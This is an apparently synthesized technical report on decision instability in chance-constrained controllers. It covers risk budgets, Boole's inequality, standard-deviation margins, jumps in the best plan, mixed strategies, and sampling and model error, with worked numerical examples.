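# Decision instability near probability cutoffs in chance-constrained controllers

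## Chance constraints and receding-horizon control

A chance-constrained controller is a program that controls a machine by choosing the best-performing plan whose probability of failure stays under a fixed limit. Engineers have proposed such controllers for small aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants, where wind, sensor error or uneven raw material makes some risk of failure unavoidable. These controllers can behave oddly when a plan's risk is close to the limit.

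*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulation in which a vehicle crosses a 100-by-100 grid with obstacles while random disturbances push it about. The controller minimized the expected path length while keeping the probability of hitting an obstacle to at most 2%. One plan had an expected length of 98.7 units and a 2.28% risk of collision, and another had an expected length of 130.8 units and a 0.64% risk. When the controller had to choose a single plan, it took the longer one, adding about a third to the journey, because the shorter one exceeded the limit by 0.28 percentage points. It would have chosen the shorter plan if the limit had been 2.3%, or if that plan's estimated risk had been 1.9%.

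Controllers of this kind spend much of their time near the risk limit. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* that a plan that minimizes cost typically pushes against the constraint boundaries. For example, the shortest path passes close to the obstacles. Reducing cost usually means accepting more risk, so the lowest-cost permitted plan tends to use most of the allowed risk.

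### What the constraint requires

Write ε for the limit, or risk budget. The chance constraint is then

Pr(failure) ≤ ε

where failure is whatever bad event the designer has specified, such as touching a wall or entering a no-fly zone. The controller cannot observe this probability. It computes an estimated risk from a model of the disturbances, and the true probability may be higher or lower.

The constraint rules out any plan whose failure probability exceeds ε, however much the plan improves the objective, and gives no credit for reducing the probability further below ε. It also ignores how bad a failure is. Ono, El Chamie and colleagues write the failure probability as the expected value of a function that equals 1 if the vehicle ever leaves the permitted region and 0 otherwise, so a scraped wing counts the same as a total loss.

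Chance constraints come from operations research. Charnes and Cooper (1959) presented them in *Chance-Constrained Programming* as a way of planning under uncertainty. The idea grew out of work on scheduling heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey, whose policy was to meet all demand even though demand would exceed supply in some weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that they wanted to express such a policy as a rule that holds almost all of the time.

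Real risk budgets can be much looser than the 1% or 0.1% common in worked examples. Before NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers entered the Martian atmosphere in January 2004, ground operators had to decide whether to correct their trajectories. According to Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, the operators used minimum probabilities of a successful landing of 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, which correspond to ε = 9% and ε = 4%.

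People applied those limits, but the risk estimates behind them came from the same sort of calculation an automatic controller makes. In *Mars Exploration Rovers Landing Dispersion Analysis*, Knocke, Wawrzyniak and colleagues describe how analysts simulated the descent many times, varying the entry conditions, atmosphere and spacecraft properties, to produce an ellipse of likely landing points. They laid the ellipse over a hazard map and combined the chance of landing on each type of terrain with the chance that the lander would stay within its design limits there. Parts of the map also used cutoffs. Analysts marked areas of Gusev crater, Spirit's destination, as not survivable wherever measures of the predicted wind passed set values, and for one broad region in the south, a 10% change in those values could move the boundary significantly. Both rovers landed safely, but two successes are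 very weak evidence of whether the estimates were right.

### One step or the whole trajectory

A plan covers many time steps. The designer can limit the probability of failure at each step separately, using single (or individual) chance constraints, or limit the probability of any failure along the whole trajectory, using a joint chance constraint.

Limiting the chance of failure at each step allows a much higher chance of failure over the whole plan. If a 20-step plan has a 1% chance of failure at each step, and failures at different steps are independent, the chance of getting through all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The vehicle can therefore fail on about 18% of its runs while meeting a 1% limit at every step. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) criticizes some existing controllers for constraining each predicted time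 point and so not delivering the stated level of safety for the trajectory.

Step-by-step limits are still useful in some applications. *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues, 2015) uses them, and mentions applications such as temperature bounds in a chemical reactor and meeting demand in a warehouse. In those settings, a brief violation may be tolerable because the process continues afterward. For vehicles, the joint constraint is usually the one that matters because a crash ends the run.

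Joint constraints are hard to compute with, however. As Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, explain, checking one exactly means evaluating an integral over many variables at once, and the difficulty rises with the number of dimensions. The standard way around this is Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. If F₁ is failure at step 1, F₂ failure at step 2, and so on up to step N, then

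Pr(F₁ or F₂ or … or F_N) ≤ Pr(F₁) + Pr(F₂) + … + Pr(F_N)

The designer can give each step its own budget ε_k. If the step budgets add up to no more than ε, a plan that meets all of them also meets the joint constraint, whether or not the failures are independent. Splitting a joint budget of 1% equally over 20 steps gives each step 0.05%.

An equal split of the risk is often wasteful. Ono, Williams and Blackmore describe a racing car that must keep its probability of hitting a wall under 0.1%. Driving close to the wall saves no time on a straight but shortens the path at a corner, so a good driver keeps a wide margin on the straight and takes the risk at the corner. Their planner optimizes the split together with the path, a method they call risk allocation.

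Boole's inequality also makes the controller more cautious than the budget requires, by an amount that depends on how the failures are related. If 20 failures are independent and each has a probability of 0.05%, the true joint risk is 0.995%, almost the full 1% budget. If they always happened together, the true risk would be 0.05%, a twentieth of the budget. Ono, Williams and Blackmore argue that the extra caution is small in most practical problems, since colliding with an obstacle at one step does not usually imply colliding at others. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023), however, calls the method conservative because it neglects correlations in the uncertainty.

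That objection seems strongest when the time steps are short. A vehicle that has drifted too close to a wall at step 7 is probably still too close at step 8. Halving the step length roughly doubles the number of terms in the sum but hardly changes how dangerous the trip is. A controller that relies on the inequality can then reject a plan whose true risk is well within the budget.

### The margin in standard deviations

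When position errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and the boundary is straight, the controller can replace each step's probability limit with a distance. Suppose that a vehicle's position at some step, measured in the direction of a wall, has mean m and standard deviation σ, and that the wall stands at b. The vehicle hits the wall if its position exceeds b, which happens with probability

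Pr(position > b) = 1 − Φ((b − m)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Requiring this probability to be at most ε means requiring Φ((b − m)/σ) ≥ 1 − ε. Since Φ always increases, applying its inverse to both sides preserves the inequality:

(b − m)/σ ≥ z(1 − ε), or equivalently m ≤ b − z(1 − ε)·σ

The standard normal quantile z(1 − ε) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − ε. The controller must keep the mean position at least z(1 − ε) standard deviations from the boundary. The same formula holds in two or three dimensions with σ = √(hᵀΣh), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the position and h is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. This conversion is exact for a single straight boundary and Gaussian errors.

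The table works out the margin for σ = 0.5 m. The 0.05% row is the step budget from the 20-step example above.

| Budget ε for the step | z(1 − ε) | Margin from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.16 m |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.55 m |
| 0.05% | 3.29 | 1.65 m |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 1.86 m |

Cutting the permitted risk a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, requires only 60% more margin. Small changes in distance therefore produce large changes in probability. For a vehicle exactly at the 1% margin, moving the mean position 5 cm closer to the wall raises the risk to 1.3%.

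The standard deviation usually grows as the controller predicts further ahead, because disturbances accumulate. Ono, Williams and Blackmore slow this growth with a feedback rule that corrects part of each deviation as it occurs. Once the step budgets are fixed, the margins move each wall inward by a known distance, and the optimization stays fairly easy. Obstacles in the middle of the space make the optimization harder. The vehicle may pass on either side of an obstacle but not through it, so the set of permitted plans is nonconvex, meaning a blend of two permitted plans may be forbidden.

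### Replanning at every step

Model predictive control (MPC), also called receding-horizon control, computes a new plan in every control cycle. The controller measures the machine's current state, such as its position and speed, then searches for the plan that minimizes an objective function over a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon, while satisfying all the constraints. It applies only the first control input of that plan. In the next cycle, it measures the state again and solves the problem with the horizon moved one step forward. Stochastic MPC models the disturbances as random and usually includes chance constraints.

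Replanning lets the controller respond to disturbances as they happen, but it also makes the estimated risk of the same plan change from cycle to cycle. Suppose each step adds an independent random displacement with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the plan puts the vehicle's mean position two steps ahead at 1 m from a wall. The combined standard deviation of two displacements is 0.42 m, so the wall is 2.36 standard deviations away and the estimated risk at that step is 0.92%, within a 1% budget.

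The vehicle takes its first step and a gust pushes it 0.4 m toward the wall. If the rest of the plan stays the same, the mean position is 0.6 m from the wall with one displacement still to come. That is 2 standard deviations, so the risk is 2.3%. A gust of the same size in the other direction would have reduced the risk to below two in a million. Lorenzen and colleagues point out that the probability of a violation changes between time steps even under an unchanged control law, and that this can leave the controller with no permitted plan.

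In this report, the feasible set contains all plans that satisfy every constraint, including the chance constraint, from the current state. Some papers, such as *Efficient Uniform Feasible-Set Sampling for Approximate Linear MPC* (2026), use the term for the set of states from which at least one permitted plan exists. The value function gives the cost of the best plan in the feasible set. *Safe-by-Design* (Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis, 2025) defines it as a function of the starting state and notes that it is generally not smooth.

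The value function can also be written as a function of the risk budget ε. In the grid simulation, the best single plan cost 130.8 at a budget of 2%, and a budget of 2.28% would have admitted a plan that cost 98.7. Raising the budget can only add plans to the feasible set, so the value function never rises as ε grows.

Four failures can occur near the limit. In a plan jump, a very small change in the risk budget or the starting state makes a very different plan the best one, even if the risk estimates are accurate. In a flip caused by estimation error, the estimated risk falls on the wrong side of the limit, so the controller accepts a plan it should have rejected or rejects one it should have accepted. Chattering is rapid switching between plans or controls during operation, for example because the estimated risk keeps crossing the limit from one cycle to the next. In a loss of feasibility,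 every plan available from the current state breaks some constraint, often the risk budget itself, so the controller can no longer choose the permitted plan with the lowest objective value.

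## Jumps in the best plan at the edge of the budget

The best plan can jump even when the risk estimates are exact, because a plan enters or leaves the feasible set all at once when the budget crosses its risk. Ono and colleagues give the example of a driver with two routes to the same goal. Route A has an expected cost of 20 and a 0.5% chance of failure, while route B has an expected cost of 10 and a 1.5% chance. With a budget of 1%, the controller has to take route A, at twice the expected cost.

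The value function of this problem is a step function of the budget. Below 0.5%, neither route meets the constraint, so there is no best plan. From 0.5% to just under 1.5%, the value is 20. At 1.5% it drops to 10 and stays there. Two controllers with budgets of 1.49% and 1.51% work to almost the same safety standard, but the value is 20 for the first and 10 for the second. The same drop occurs if the budget stays at 1% and route B's risk falls to 1%, for instance because the wind eases.

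The best plan jumps only when the risk of a plan with a better objective value is almost equal to the risk budget. In the example as stated, the two differ by half a percentage point, so changing either by a tenth of a point doesn't change which plan is best.

The same pattern appears in the grid simulation. The vehicle had 50 time steps, could move up to 6 units in each, and received a random displacement with a standard deviation of 1 unit in each direction. The 130.8-unit route used less than a third of the 2% risk budget. If the estimated risk of the 98.7-unit route had been 0.28 percentage points lower, that route would have met the budget and made the journey about a quarter shorter.

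### When the feasible set is convex

In a convex set, every blend of two permitted plans is also permitted. If the cost function is strictly convex, a blend of two different plans also costs less than the average of their costs. There is then only one best plan, because if two plans tied for the lowest cost, the plan halfway between them would be permitted and cheaper. A small change in the budget moves the best plan only a little, provided that some plan has a risk strictly below the budget.

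When walls are straight, errors are Gaussian and the risk budget is below 50%, the plans that meet the budget form a convex set. Suppose a vehicle's position error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A plan that passes 1 m from a wall has a 2.3% risk of touching it, and one that passes at 1.4 m has a 0.26% risk, for an average of 1.3%. The plan halfway between them passes at 1.2 m and has a risk of 0.8%. Blending the two plans gives a risk below their average because the risk curve flattens as distance from the wall grows. The same holds when the controller adds the risks of many steps, as it does with Boole's inequality. The curve bends the other way only when the mean position is beyond the wall, where the risk exceeds 50%, and any budget below 50% excludes such plans.

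The one-half limit also appears when the uncertain quantities multiply the plan instead of adding to it. Let x be a vector of thruster settings and ξ a Gaussian vector of uncertain thruster strengths, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Requiring the total effect xᵀξ to stay below b with probability at least 1 − ε is the same as requiring

μᵀx + z(1 − ε)·√(xᵀΣx) ≤ b

The square root is the standard deviation of the total effect. The standard deviation for a blend of two plans never exceeds the same blend of their standard deviations. The permitted set is therefore convex when ε is at most one half, because z(1 − ε) is then zero or positive. The argument fails for larger ε, where z(1 − ε) is negative. *On the Convexity of Level-sets of Probability Functions* (Laguel, Van Ackooij and colleagues, 2021) cites this as a well-known case in which convexity depends on the required probability.

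A theorem by András Prékopa gives a more general guarantee under two conditions. First, the probability density of the disturbance must be log-concave, which means that its value halfway between two points is at least the geometric mean of its values at those points. Normal distributions and uniform distributions over convex regions meet this condition. Second, the pairs of plan and disturbance that lead to a safe outcome must form a convex set. A plan halfway between two others then has a success probability of at least the geometric mean of theirs, so if both succeed with probability 99% or more, the halfway plan does too. The theorem applies to a constraint on the whole trajectory without the extra caution that Boole's inequality adds.

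The condition on safe pairs is hard to satisfy. Laguel and colleagues call it rather exceptional, and the thruster example violates it because the plan and the disturbance multiply each other. For a wider range of problems, they compute a threshold p* such that the feasible set is convex whenever the required success probability is at least p*. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the feasible set may still be convex below p*. The threshold can also become more restrictive as the number of random quantities grows. When the required probability is below p*, they suggest running the optimizer from several starting points or using a global search.

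### Obstacles, several peaks and finite samples

In *Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Approaches for Affine Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programs*, Cui, Liu and Pang (2021) describe the feasible sets of chance-constrained problems as usually nonconvex, even when the underlying constraints are linear. Obstacle avoidance is one of their applications.

Suppose an obstacle is 2 m wide, the position error again has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the budget at the moment of passing is 1%. The vehicle needs a margin of 1.16 m, so its mean path must run at least 2.16 m to the left or right of the obstacle's center. The path halfway between the two closest allowed paths goes through the middle of the obstacle and has about a 95% chance of a collision.

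Disturbances with several peaks can split the feasible set even when there is no obstacle. Suppose the air in a corridor 4 m wide is still in 98% of runs, a gust pushes the vehicle 3 m to the left in 1%, and a gust pushes it 3 m to the right in the other 1%. A vehicle in the middle hits a wall in either gust, so its risk is 2%. A vehicle 1.5 m to either side of the middle hits a wall only if the gust pushes it toward the nearer wall, so its risk is 1%. With a budget of 1.5%, the vehicle may keep left or keep right but may not use the middle. Prékopa's theorem does not apply because the density has separate peaks. Henrion and Römisch, in *Metric regularity and quantitative stability in stochastic programs with probabilistic constraints*, use a weaker requirement, r-concavity, which admits more distributions, including Student and Pareto. It also rules out separate peaks, because the density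 between two points may not fall below the smaller of its values at those points.

Finite samples can create the same problem even when the true distribution has only one peak. Many controllers estimate risk by drawing disturbances at random and counting how many make the plan fail. With 100 samples and a 1% budget, a plan may fail on any one sample but not on two. If the samples include one strong gust to the left and one to the right, the controller faces the corridor problem again. Henrion and Römisch note that replacing a distribution with a discrete one can make a convex problem nonconvex. The optimizer must also choose which samples the plan may fail on, which makes the task a mixed-integer program, where some variables must be whole numbers. Sampling also adds error to the risk estimate.

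Nonconvexity permits jumps but does not guarantee them. Suppose the vehicle approaches the 2 m obstacle along a line half a meter to the right of its center. With a 1% budget, passing on the right means moving 1.66 m sideways, and passing on the left means moving 2.66 m. Tightening the budget to 0.1% adds 0.38 m to both distances, so the best path shifts outward by that amount but stays on the right. It does not jump as the budget changes, even though the feasible set is in two pieces at every budget.

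A jump does occur if the approach line moves across the center. A vehicle 1 cm to either side of the center passes on that side, so a 2 cm shift in the starting position moves the path by more than 4 m. The objective value hardly changes, since the two detours are equally long at the center. A single jump does little harm, but repeated jumps can be dangerous, and hysteresis is one way to prevent them.

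Narrow gaps cause jumps in both the best path and its objective value. Suppose a short route goes through a gap and a long one goes around it. If the gap is 2.6 m wide, a vehicle on the center line has a 0.93% chance of touching either side, which is within a 1% budget. The permitted paths extend only about 7 cm to each side of the center line. If the gap is 2.5 m wide, the risk is 1.24% on the center line and higher on every other path through the gap, so the controller has to take the long route. As the gap narrows, the band of permitted paths shrinks to a single line when the gap is about 2.58 m wide, and then vanishes. At that point the objective value jumps by the full difference between the two routes, however large.

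### What continuity theory requires

The standard result on how optimal choices respond to changes in a problem is Berge's maximum theorem, which the mathematician Claude Berge proved in 1959. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (2013) restates it before extending it to a wider class of feasible sets. Let θ be the input that changes, such as the risk budget or the starting state. The theorem assumes that:

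- the cost is a continuous function of θ and the plan
- for every θ, the feasible set is nonempty and compact, which in ordinary space means bounded and including its boundary
- the feasible set changes continuously with θ

The value function is then continuous, and the set of best plans is compact and upper semicontinuous.

A set that depends on a parameter θ is continuous at θ₀ if it is both upper and lower semicontinuous there. Upper semicontinuity means that the sets for nearby values of θ contain nothing far from the set at θ₀. Lower semicontinuity means that every member of the set at θ₀ has a close neighbor in the sets for nearby values. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) illustrates the difference with a set that contains only 0 for t < 1 and is the interval [0, 1] at t = 1. This set is upper semicontinuous at t = 1 because the smaller sets lie inside the larger one, but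 it is not lower semicontinuous because 1 has no close neighbor in the sets for t just below 1.

The two-route problem behaves the same way. At a budget of exactly 1.5%, the feasible set contains A and B. At 1.499% it contains only A, and no permitted plan is close to B. Lower semicontinuity therefore fails at 1.5%, so the theorem does not apply and the cost can jump. The condition also fails for a gap that is just wide enough.

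However, all of Berge's conditions can hold for the vehicle approaching the middle of an obstacle. When passing on either side costs the same, the set of best plans contains a path on each side. Moving the vehicle slightly removes one of these paths from the set, which upper semicontinuity allows. The theorem therefore guarantees a continuous cost but not a continuous plan. Guaranteeing a continuous plan also requires assuming that there is only one best plan.

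Berge's conditions are hard to check for a chance constraint because the feasible set depends on a probability that may have no simple formula. *Perturbation analysis of chance-constrained programs under variation of all constraint data* (Henrion, 2003) gives conditions that refer only to the original problem. If the problem is convex, its set of best plans is nonempty and bounded, and some plan has a risk strictly below the budget, then the value function is continuous at that budget and the set of best plans is upper semicontinuous. The requirement that some plan has a risk strictly below the budget is a form of the Slater condition, a standard assumption in optimization.

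For nonconvex problems, Henrion uses metric regularity. Roughly, this condition requires that if a plan near the best one falls slightly short of the required success probability, some permitted plan lies within a distance proportional to the shortfall. This must remain true when the required probability changes slightly. The center line through a gap that is only just wide enough does not meet this condition. It is the safest path in its neighborhood, so if the designer tightens the budget slightly, no nearby path meets it. Route B at a budget of 1.5% fails for the same reason.

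Even where metric regularity holds, Henrion's results for nonconvex problems generally cover only a neighborhood of the current best plans. They can show that a path to the left of an obstacle changes gradually with the budget, but this does not rule out a better path becoming feasible elsewhere. They establish that the optimal value and the plan are stable under sufficiently small changes, but do not specify how small the changes must be.

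The controller may also have the wrong probability distribution. Henrion and Römisch (2004), in *Hölder and Lipschitz stability of solution sets in programs with probabilistic constraints*, study what happens when an estimate replaces the true distribution. They measure the error by the Kolmogorov distance, the largest difference between the two cumulative distribution functions. If the original problem is convex, its set of best plans is nonempty and bounded, and some plan exceeds the required probability, then the optimal objective value changes at most in proportion to the error when the error is small. The estimated problem need not be convex, so the result covers distributions estimated from samples.

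The best plan is more sensitive than the cost. Under additional assumptions, Henrion and Römisch show that the set of best plans moves by at most a constant times the square root of the error, so making the error 100 times smaller tightens this bound only tenfold. They also give an example in which this rate cannot be improved, with two random quantities, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a single best plan at about (0.71, 0.71). Shifting both quantities down by 0.01 changes the distribution function by at most 2 percentage points, but plans as far as 0.17 from the original one then tie for best.

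Convexity alone does not prevent jumps. In another of their examples, the problem is convex, but the highest success probability that any plan can reach is exactly the required 25%, which violates the assumption that there is room to spare. The best plan is (1, 0.5). Mixing even a tiny share of a particular second distribution into the original leaves (0.75, 0.75) as the only permitted plan. If the distribution shifts slightly in the wrong direction, no plan is permitted. A controller could face this problem if, after a disturbance, the risk of its safest plan exactly equaled the budget.

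### Choosing between two plans at random

Ono and colleagues propose a remedy, which they call a mixed strategy, for the case in which a plan with a better objective value lies just over the risk budget. The controller chooses at random between that plan and a safe one, with fixed probabilities, and then follows the chosen plan to the end.

In the two-route problem, let q be the probability of choosing route B. The overall chance of failure is

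(1 − q)·0.5% + q·1.5% = 0.5% + q·1%

and the expected cost is (1 − q)·20 + q·10 = 20 − 10q. A fair coin, with q = 0.5, gives a 1% chance of failure and an expected cost of 15. This meets the budget and is cheaper than route A. On a graph with risk on one axis and cost on the other, routes A and B are two separate points, and the mixed strategies fill in the straight line between them.

| Budget | Best single plan | Its cost | Best chance of choosing B | Expected cost of the mix |
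|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | none | – | none | – |
| 0.5% | A | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| 0.75% | A | 20 | 25% | 17.5 |
| 1% | A | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| 1.4% | A | 20 | 90% | 11 |
| 1.5% | B | 10 | 100% | 10 |

With mixing, the expected cost falls gradually as the budget rises, instead of dropping suddenly at 1.5%. The probability of taking each route also changes smoothly, but the vehicle still takes either A or B, so its plan can differ greatly from one run to the next. Mixing does not help when the budget is below 0.5%, because no combination of the two routes is safer than route A.

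With one chance constraint, the controller never needs to mix more than two plans. Each plan is a point on the graph of risk and cost, and mixing plans can reach any point in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. The lowest-cost mix at a given budget lies on the lower edge of this hull, where every point is either a single plan or on a straight line between two plans. More generally, Ono and colleagues show that a problem with K such constraints needs at most K + 1 plans.

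They also show that the saving equals the duality gap. To define it, replace the constraint with a price λ for each percentage point of risk, and let the controller minimize

cost + λ·(risk − ε)

A permitted plan has a risk of at most ε, so for any price of zero or more, the added term cannot raise its total. The minimum is therefore no higher than the cost of the best permitted plan, and each price gives a lower bound on that cost. The duality gap is the difference between that cost and the highest of these lower bounds.

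In the two-route problem with a 1% budget, route A has a total of 20 − 0.5λ and route B has a total of 10 + 0.5λ. The smaller of the two is highest at λ = 10, where both equal 15 and either route is optimal. The best single plan has a cost of 20, so the duality gap is 5, the same amount by which the coin toss lowers the cost. The method finds the plans to mix by adjusting λ until a plan below the budget and a plan above it have the same total.

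A convex problem that satisfies the Slater condition has no duality gap, so mixing plans brings no benefit. Mixing can help only if the problem is nonconvex, and even then the best mix may be a single plan.

### How much mixing saves

On the grid, the best mix assigned a probability of 17% to the 130.8-unit route and 83% to the 98.7-unit route. The expected length was 104.2 units, a fifth shorter than the 130.8-unit route alone, and the collision risk was exactly 2%. Computing the mix took 20.52 seconds, compared with 20.38 seconds for the single plan.

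The saving comes with a higher risk of collision, which rises from 0.64% to 2% because the controller uses the whole budget instead of about a third of it. This is no reason to object if the full 2% is acceptable, but someone who regards the budget as an outer limit and would rather stay below it may prefer the longer route.

The grid result may also overstate the saving. Ono and colleagues used an iterative price-based method for the single-plan problem too, and such a method can miss permitted plans. For instance, a route 115 units long with a 1.9% risk would meet the budget and be shorter than 130.8 units. But at every price, one of the two routes in the mix would have a lower total, so the search would never find the 115-unit route. If such a route exists on this grid, both the jump between single plans and the benefit of mixing are smaller than the published figures.

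The mixed strategy helped less in a test on 200 random problems. In each one, Ono and colleagues placed four square obstacles, with sides of 1 to 3 units, at random between a start and a goal 10 units apart. The mixed strategy had a lower expected cost in 37 problems and the same cost in the other 163. They report that the improvement was often marginal. These results suggest that large reductions in cost are uncommon in ordinary obstacle fields, and that the grid is more a demonstration than a typical case.

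Mixing helps whenever the budget falls in a range where the value function lies above the straight line between two plans. This can happen well away from a jump or without one, so the 37 problems are not a count of plan jumps. Measuring how often jumps occur would require varying the budget or the risk estimates within each problem and recording how far the best plan moved.

### When someone knows how the coin landed

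An obvious objection to mixed strategies is that they satisfy the constraint only until the coin lands. On the grid, the vehicle takes the shorter route 83% of the time, and that route still has a 2.28% chance of a collision, which exceeds the 2% budget. Ono and colleagues accept that the chosen plan may violate the constraint for a person who knows the result of the coin flip in advance.

They reply with the example of a fleet. An operator who wants to limit the share of vehicles that fail can send some to each destination without tossing a coin. With the figures from the grid, 170 of 1,000 vehicles would take the longer route and 830 the shorter one. The expected number of collisions is about 1 in the first group and 19 in the second, for a total of 20, or 2% of the fleet. They argue that, for a single vehicle, the probability of failure stays within the limit for any observer who does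 not know the result of the toss.

The fleet argument works if the budget is meant to limit total losses, so a company that delivers parcels by drone could reasonably adopt it. It works less well if the budget is meant to protect each vehicle or the people in it, because 830 of the 1,000 vehicles would exceed the limit and their passengers would gain nothing from the other 170 being safer. Hiding the result from an observer would not help those passengers either.

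The same objection arises in practice with model predictive control, because the controller replans at every step and already has the result of the coin toss. If it chooses the shorter route and then checks the remaining risk against the same 2% budget, it may reject the route it has just chosen. If it tosses the coin again at each step, it may keep changing direction, and the calculated risk no longer describes what the vehicle does. Ono and colleagues avoid both problems by tossing once and keeping to the result. A controller that replans would need a rule that keeps the original choice and allows the chosen plan to exceed the budget on later checks.

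## Errors in the estimated risk

A controller can also change its plan when the task has not changed, because it acts on an estimate of each plan's risk. The estimate may rest on too few simulated runs, or the model used to simulate them may be wrong.

### Sampling error near the budget

Suppose a plan has a true risk of 0.9% and the budget is 1%. The controller simulates the plan 1,000 times with random disturbances and accepts it if at most 10 runs fail. On average 9 runs fail, but the number varies between batches with a standard deviation of about 3. The number of failures X follows a binomial distribution, so the probability that the controller rejects the plan is

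Pr(X ≥ 11) = 1 − Σ C(1000, i)·0.009^i·0.991^(1000−i) ≈ 29%

where the sum runs from i = 0 to 10 and C(1000, i) is the number of ways to pick i runs out of 1,000. If the controller replans with 1,000 fresh runs, the two tests disagree when one accepts the plan and the other rejects it. The probability of that is 2 × 0.29 × 0.71, or about 41%.

The table gives the same figures for other plans, still with a 1% budget.

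| True risk | Rejected, 1,000 runs | Two tests disagree, 1,000 runs | Rejected, 10,000 runs | Two tests disagree, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.7% | almost never | almost never |
| 0.9% | 29% | 41% | 13% | 23% |
| 1.1% | 54% | 50% | 82% | 30% |
| 1.5% | 88% | 21% | almost always | almost never |

Using ten times as many runs reduces the typical error by a factor of only about three. With 100,000 runs, the controller would reject the plan with a true risk of 0.9% about once in 2,000 tests.

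A wrong test result changes the decision only if it rejects the best allowed plan or passes a forbidden plan with a better objective value. In the two-route example, route B has a better objective value and a true risk of 1.5%, so a controller that used 1,000 runs would take this forbidden route about 12% of the time. This kind of error becomes more likely as the number of plans grows. With ten such plans, each tested on its own 1,000 runs, at least one would pass 71% of the time. An optimizer compares far more than ten plans, and it tends to select those whose risk has been underestimated.

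Reusing the same simulated disturbances would make two tests of the same plan from the same state agree, even when the result is wrong. A plan rejected by mistake would then be rejected again whenever it was retested from that state.

Checking a plan against a smaller risk budget takes many more runs. To estimate a risk p with a standard error of 10% of p, the controller needs about 100/p runs, which is 10,000 for a risk of 1% and a million for 0.01%. With only 1,000 runs, a plan with a true risk of 0.1% has a 37% chance of showing no failures, so it would often pass a test against a 0.01% budget.

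In *A Probabilistic Particle-Control Approximation of Chance-Constrained Stochastic Predictive Control*, Blackmore, Ono and colleagues (2010) simulated a ground vehicle whose brakes had a 0.1% chance of failing in each second. The vehicle had to reach a goal quickly without hitting a wall 4 m beyond it, and the risk budget was one in a million. In a typical case, none of the 100 samples included a brake failure, so the controller chose a fast approach with a true risk of about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the budget. When the samples did include a brake failure, the plan was very different. They then used importance sampling, which draws brake failures more often than they really occur and gives each one less weight to compensate. This brought the true risk of a typical plan to about one in a million.

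### When the assumed spread is wrong

More simulation runs reduce sampling error, but they do not correct a mistake in the simulation model. Suppose position errors are Gaussian and the allowed risk of hitting a wall is 0.01%, so the controller keeps the vehicle 3.72 standard deviations from the wall. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, the same distance is only 3.72/1.1 = 3.38 true standard deviations, and the risk is 0.036%, about 3.6 times the limit.

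| Budget | Margin in assumed standard deviations | True risk if the spread is 10% larger | True risk if the spread is 20% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.036% | 0.097% |

The spread matters more when the budget is smaller. At a margin of z standard deviations, a 1% increase in the spread raises the risk by about z·φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) percent, where φ is the standard normal density. The increase is about 6% for a budget of 1% and 15% for a budget of 0.01%. Overestimating the spread makes the controller too cautious. If the true spread is 10% smaller than assumed, a plan with an estimated risk of 0.01% has a true risk of about 0.002%.

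An estimated standard deviation can easily be off by 10%. With n independent Gaussian measurements, the typical relative error is about 1/√(2n), which is 10% for 50 measurements. Reducing it to 1% takes 5,000 measurements. Satellite operators have similar difficulty estimating the size of errors in orbit data.

The shape of the error distribution can matter even more than its spread. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavier tails than the normal distribution. If the position errors followed this distribution and had exactly the standard deviation the controller uses, the risk at a margin of 3.72 standard deviations would be 0.38%, or 38 times the risk budget.

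### Sample average approximation

Most controllers that plan with samples use one of two methods. One is sample average approximation, in which the controller draws N random disturbances and finds the best-performing plan that fails on no more than a set share of them. The simplest choice for this share is the risk budget itself.

This version offers no useful guarantee for a small sample, since a plan whose true risk exactly equals the budget passes only about half the time. The guarantee concerns what happens as N grows. Luedtke and Ahmed (2008), in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, consider a problem with K possible plans. They prove that the method finds the true optimal cost with probability at least

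1 − (K + 1)·exp(−2Nκ²)

Here κ is the gap between the budget and either the best plan's risk or the risk of the least risky forbidden plan, whichever gap is smaller. Halving κ quadruples the number of samples needed for the same confidence. Because κ is not known in advance, the controller cannot use the formula to choose how many samples to draw. Henrion (2013), in *A Critical Note on Empirical (Sample Average, Monte Carlo) Approximation*, warns more generally that exponential estimates of this kind may contain unknown constants. The required sample size can then be arbitrarily large, even for Gaussian distributions.

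Blackmore and colleagues measured how much the plans vary by simulating a Boeing 747 in turbulence, with a 10% limit on the chance of leaving a specified flight envelope. They computed 40 plans, each from a new set of 200 samples, and then estimated each plan's true risk with a million simulations. These estimates averaged 10.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. If the risks were roughly normally distributed, nearly two-thirds of the plans exceeded the limit. An average above 10% is expected from an optimizer that favors plans that look safer than they are.

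In another simulation, the controller for a small aircraft flying around obstacles used 50 samples, so each sample counted for 2 percentage points of risk. When the controller allowed two samples to collide, it chose a path through a narrow corridor. When it allowed only one, the aircraft went around the largest obstacle, which used 1% more fuel. A single sample can therefore change the route, even when the two routes use almost the same amount of fuel.

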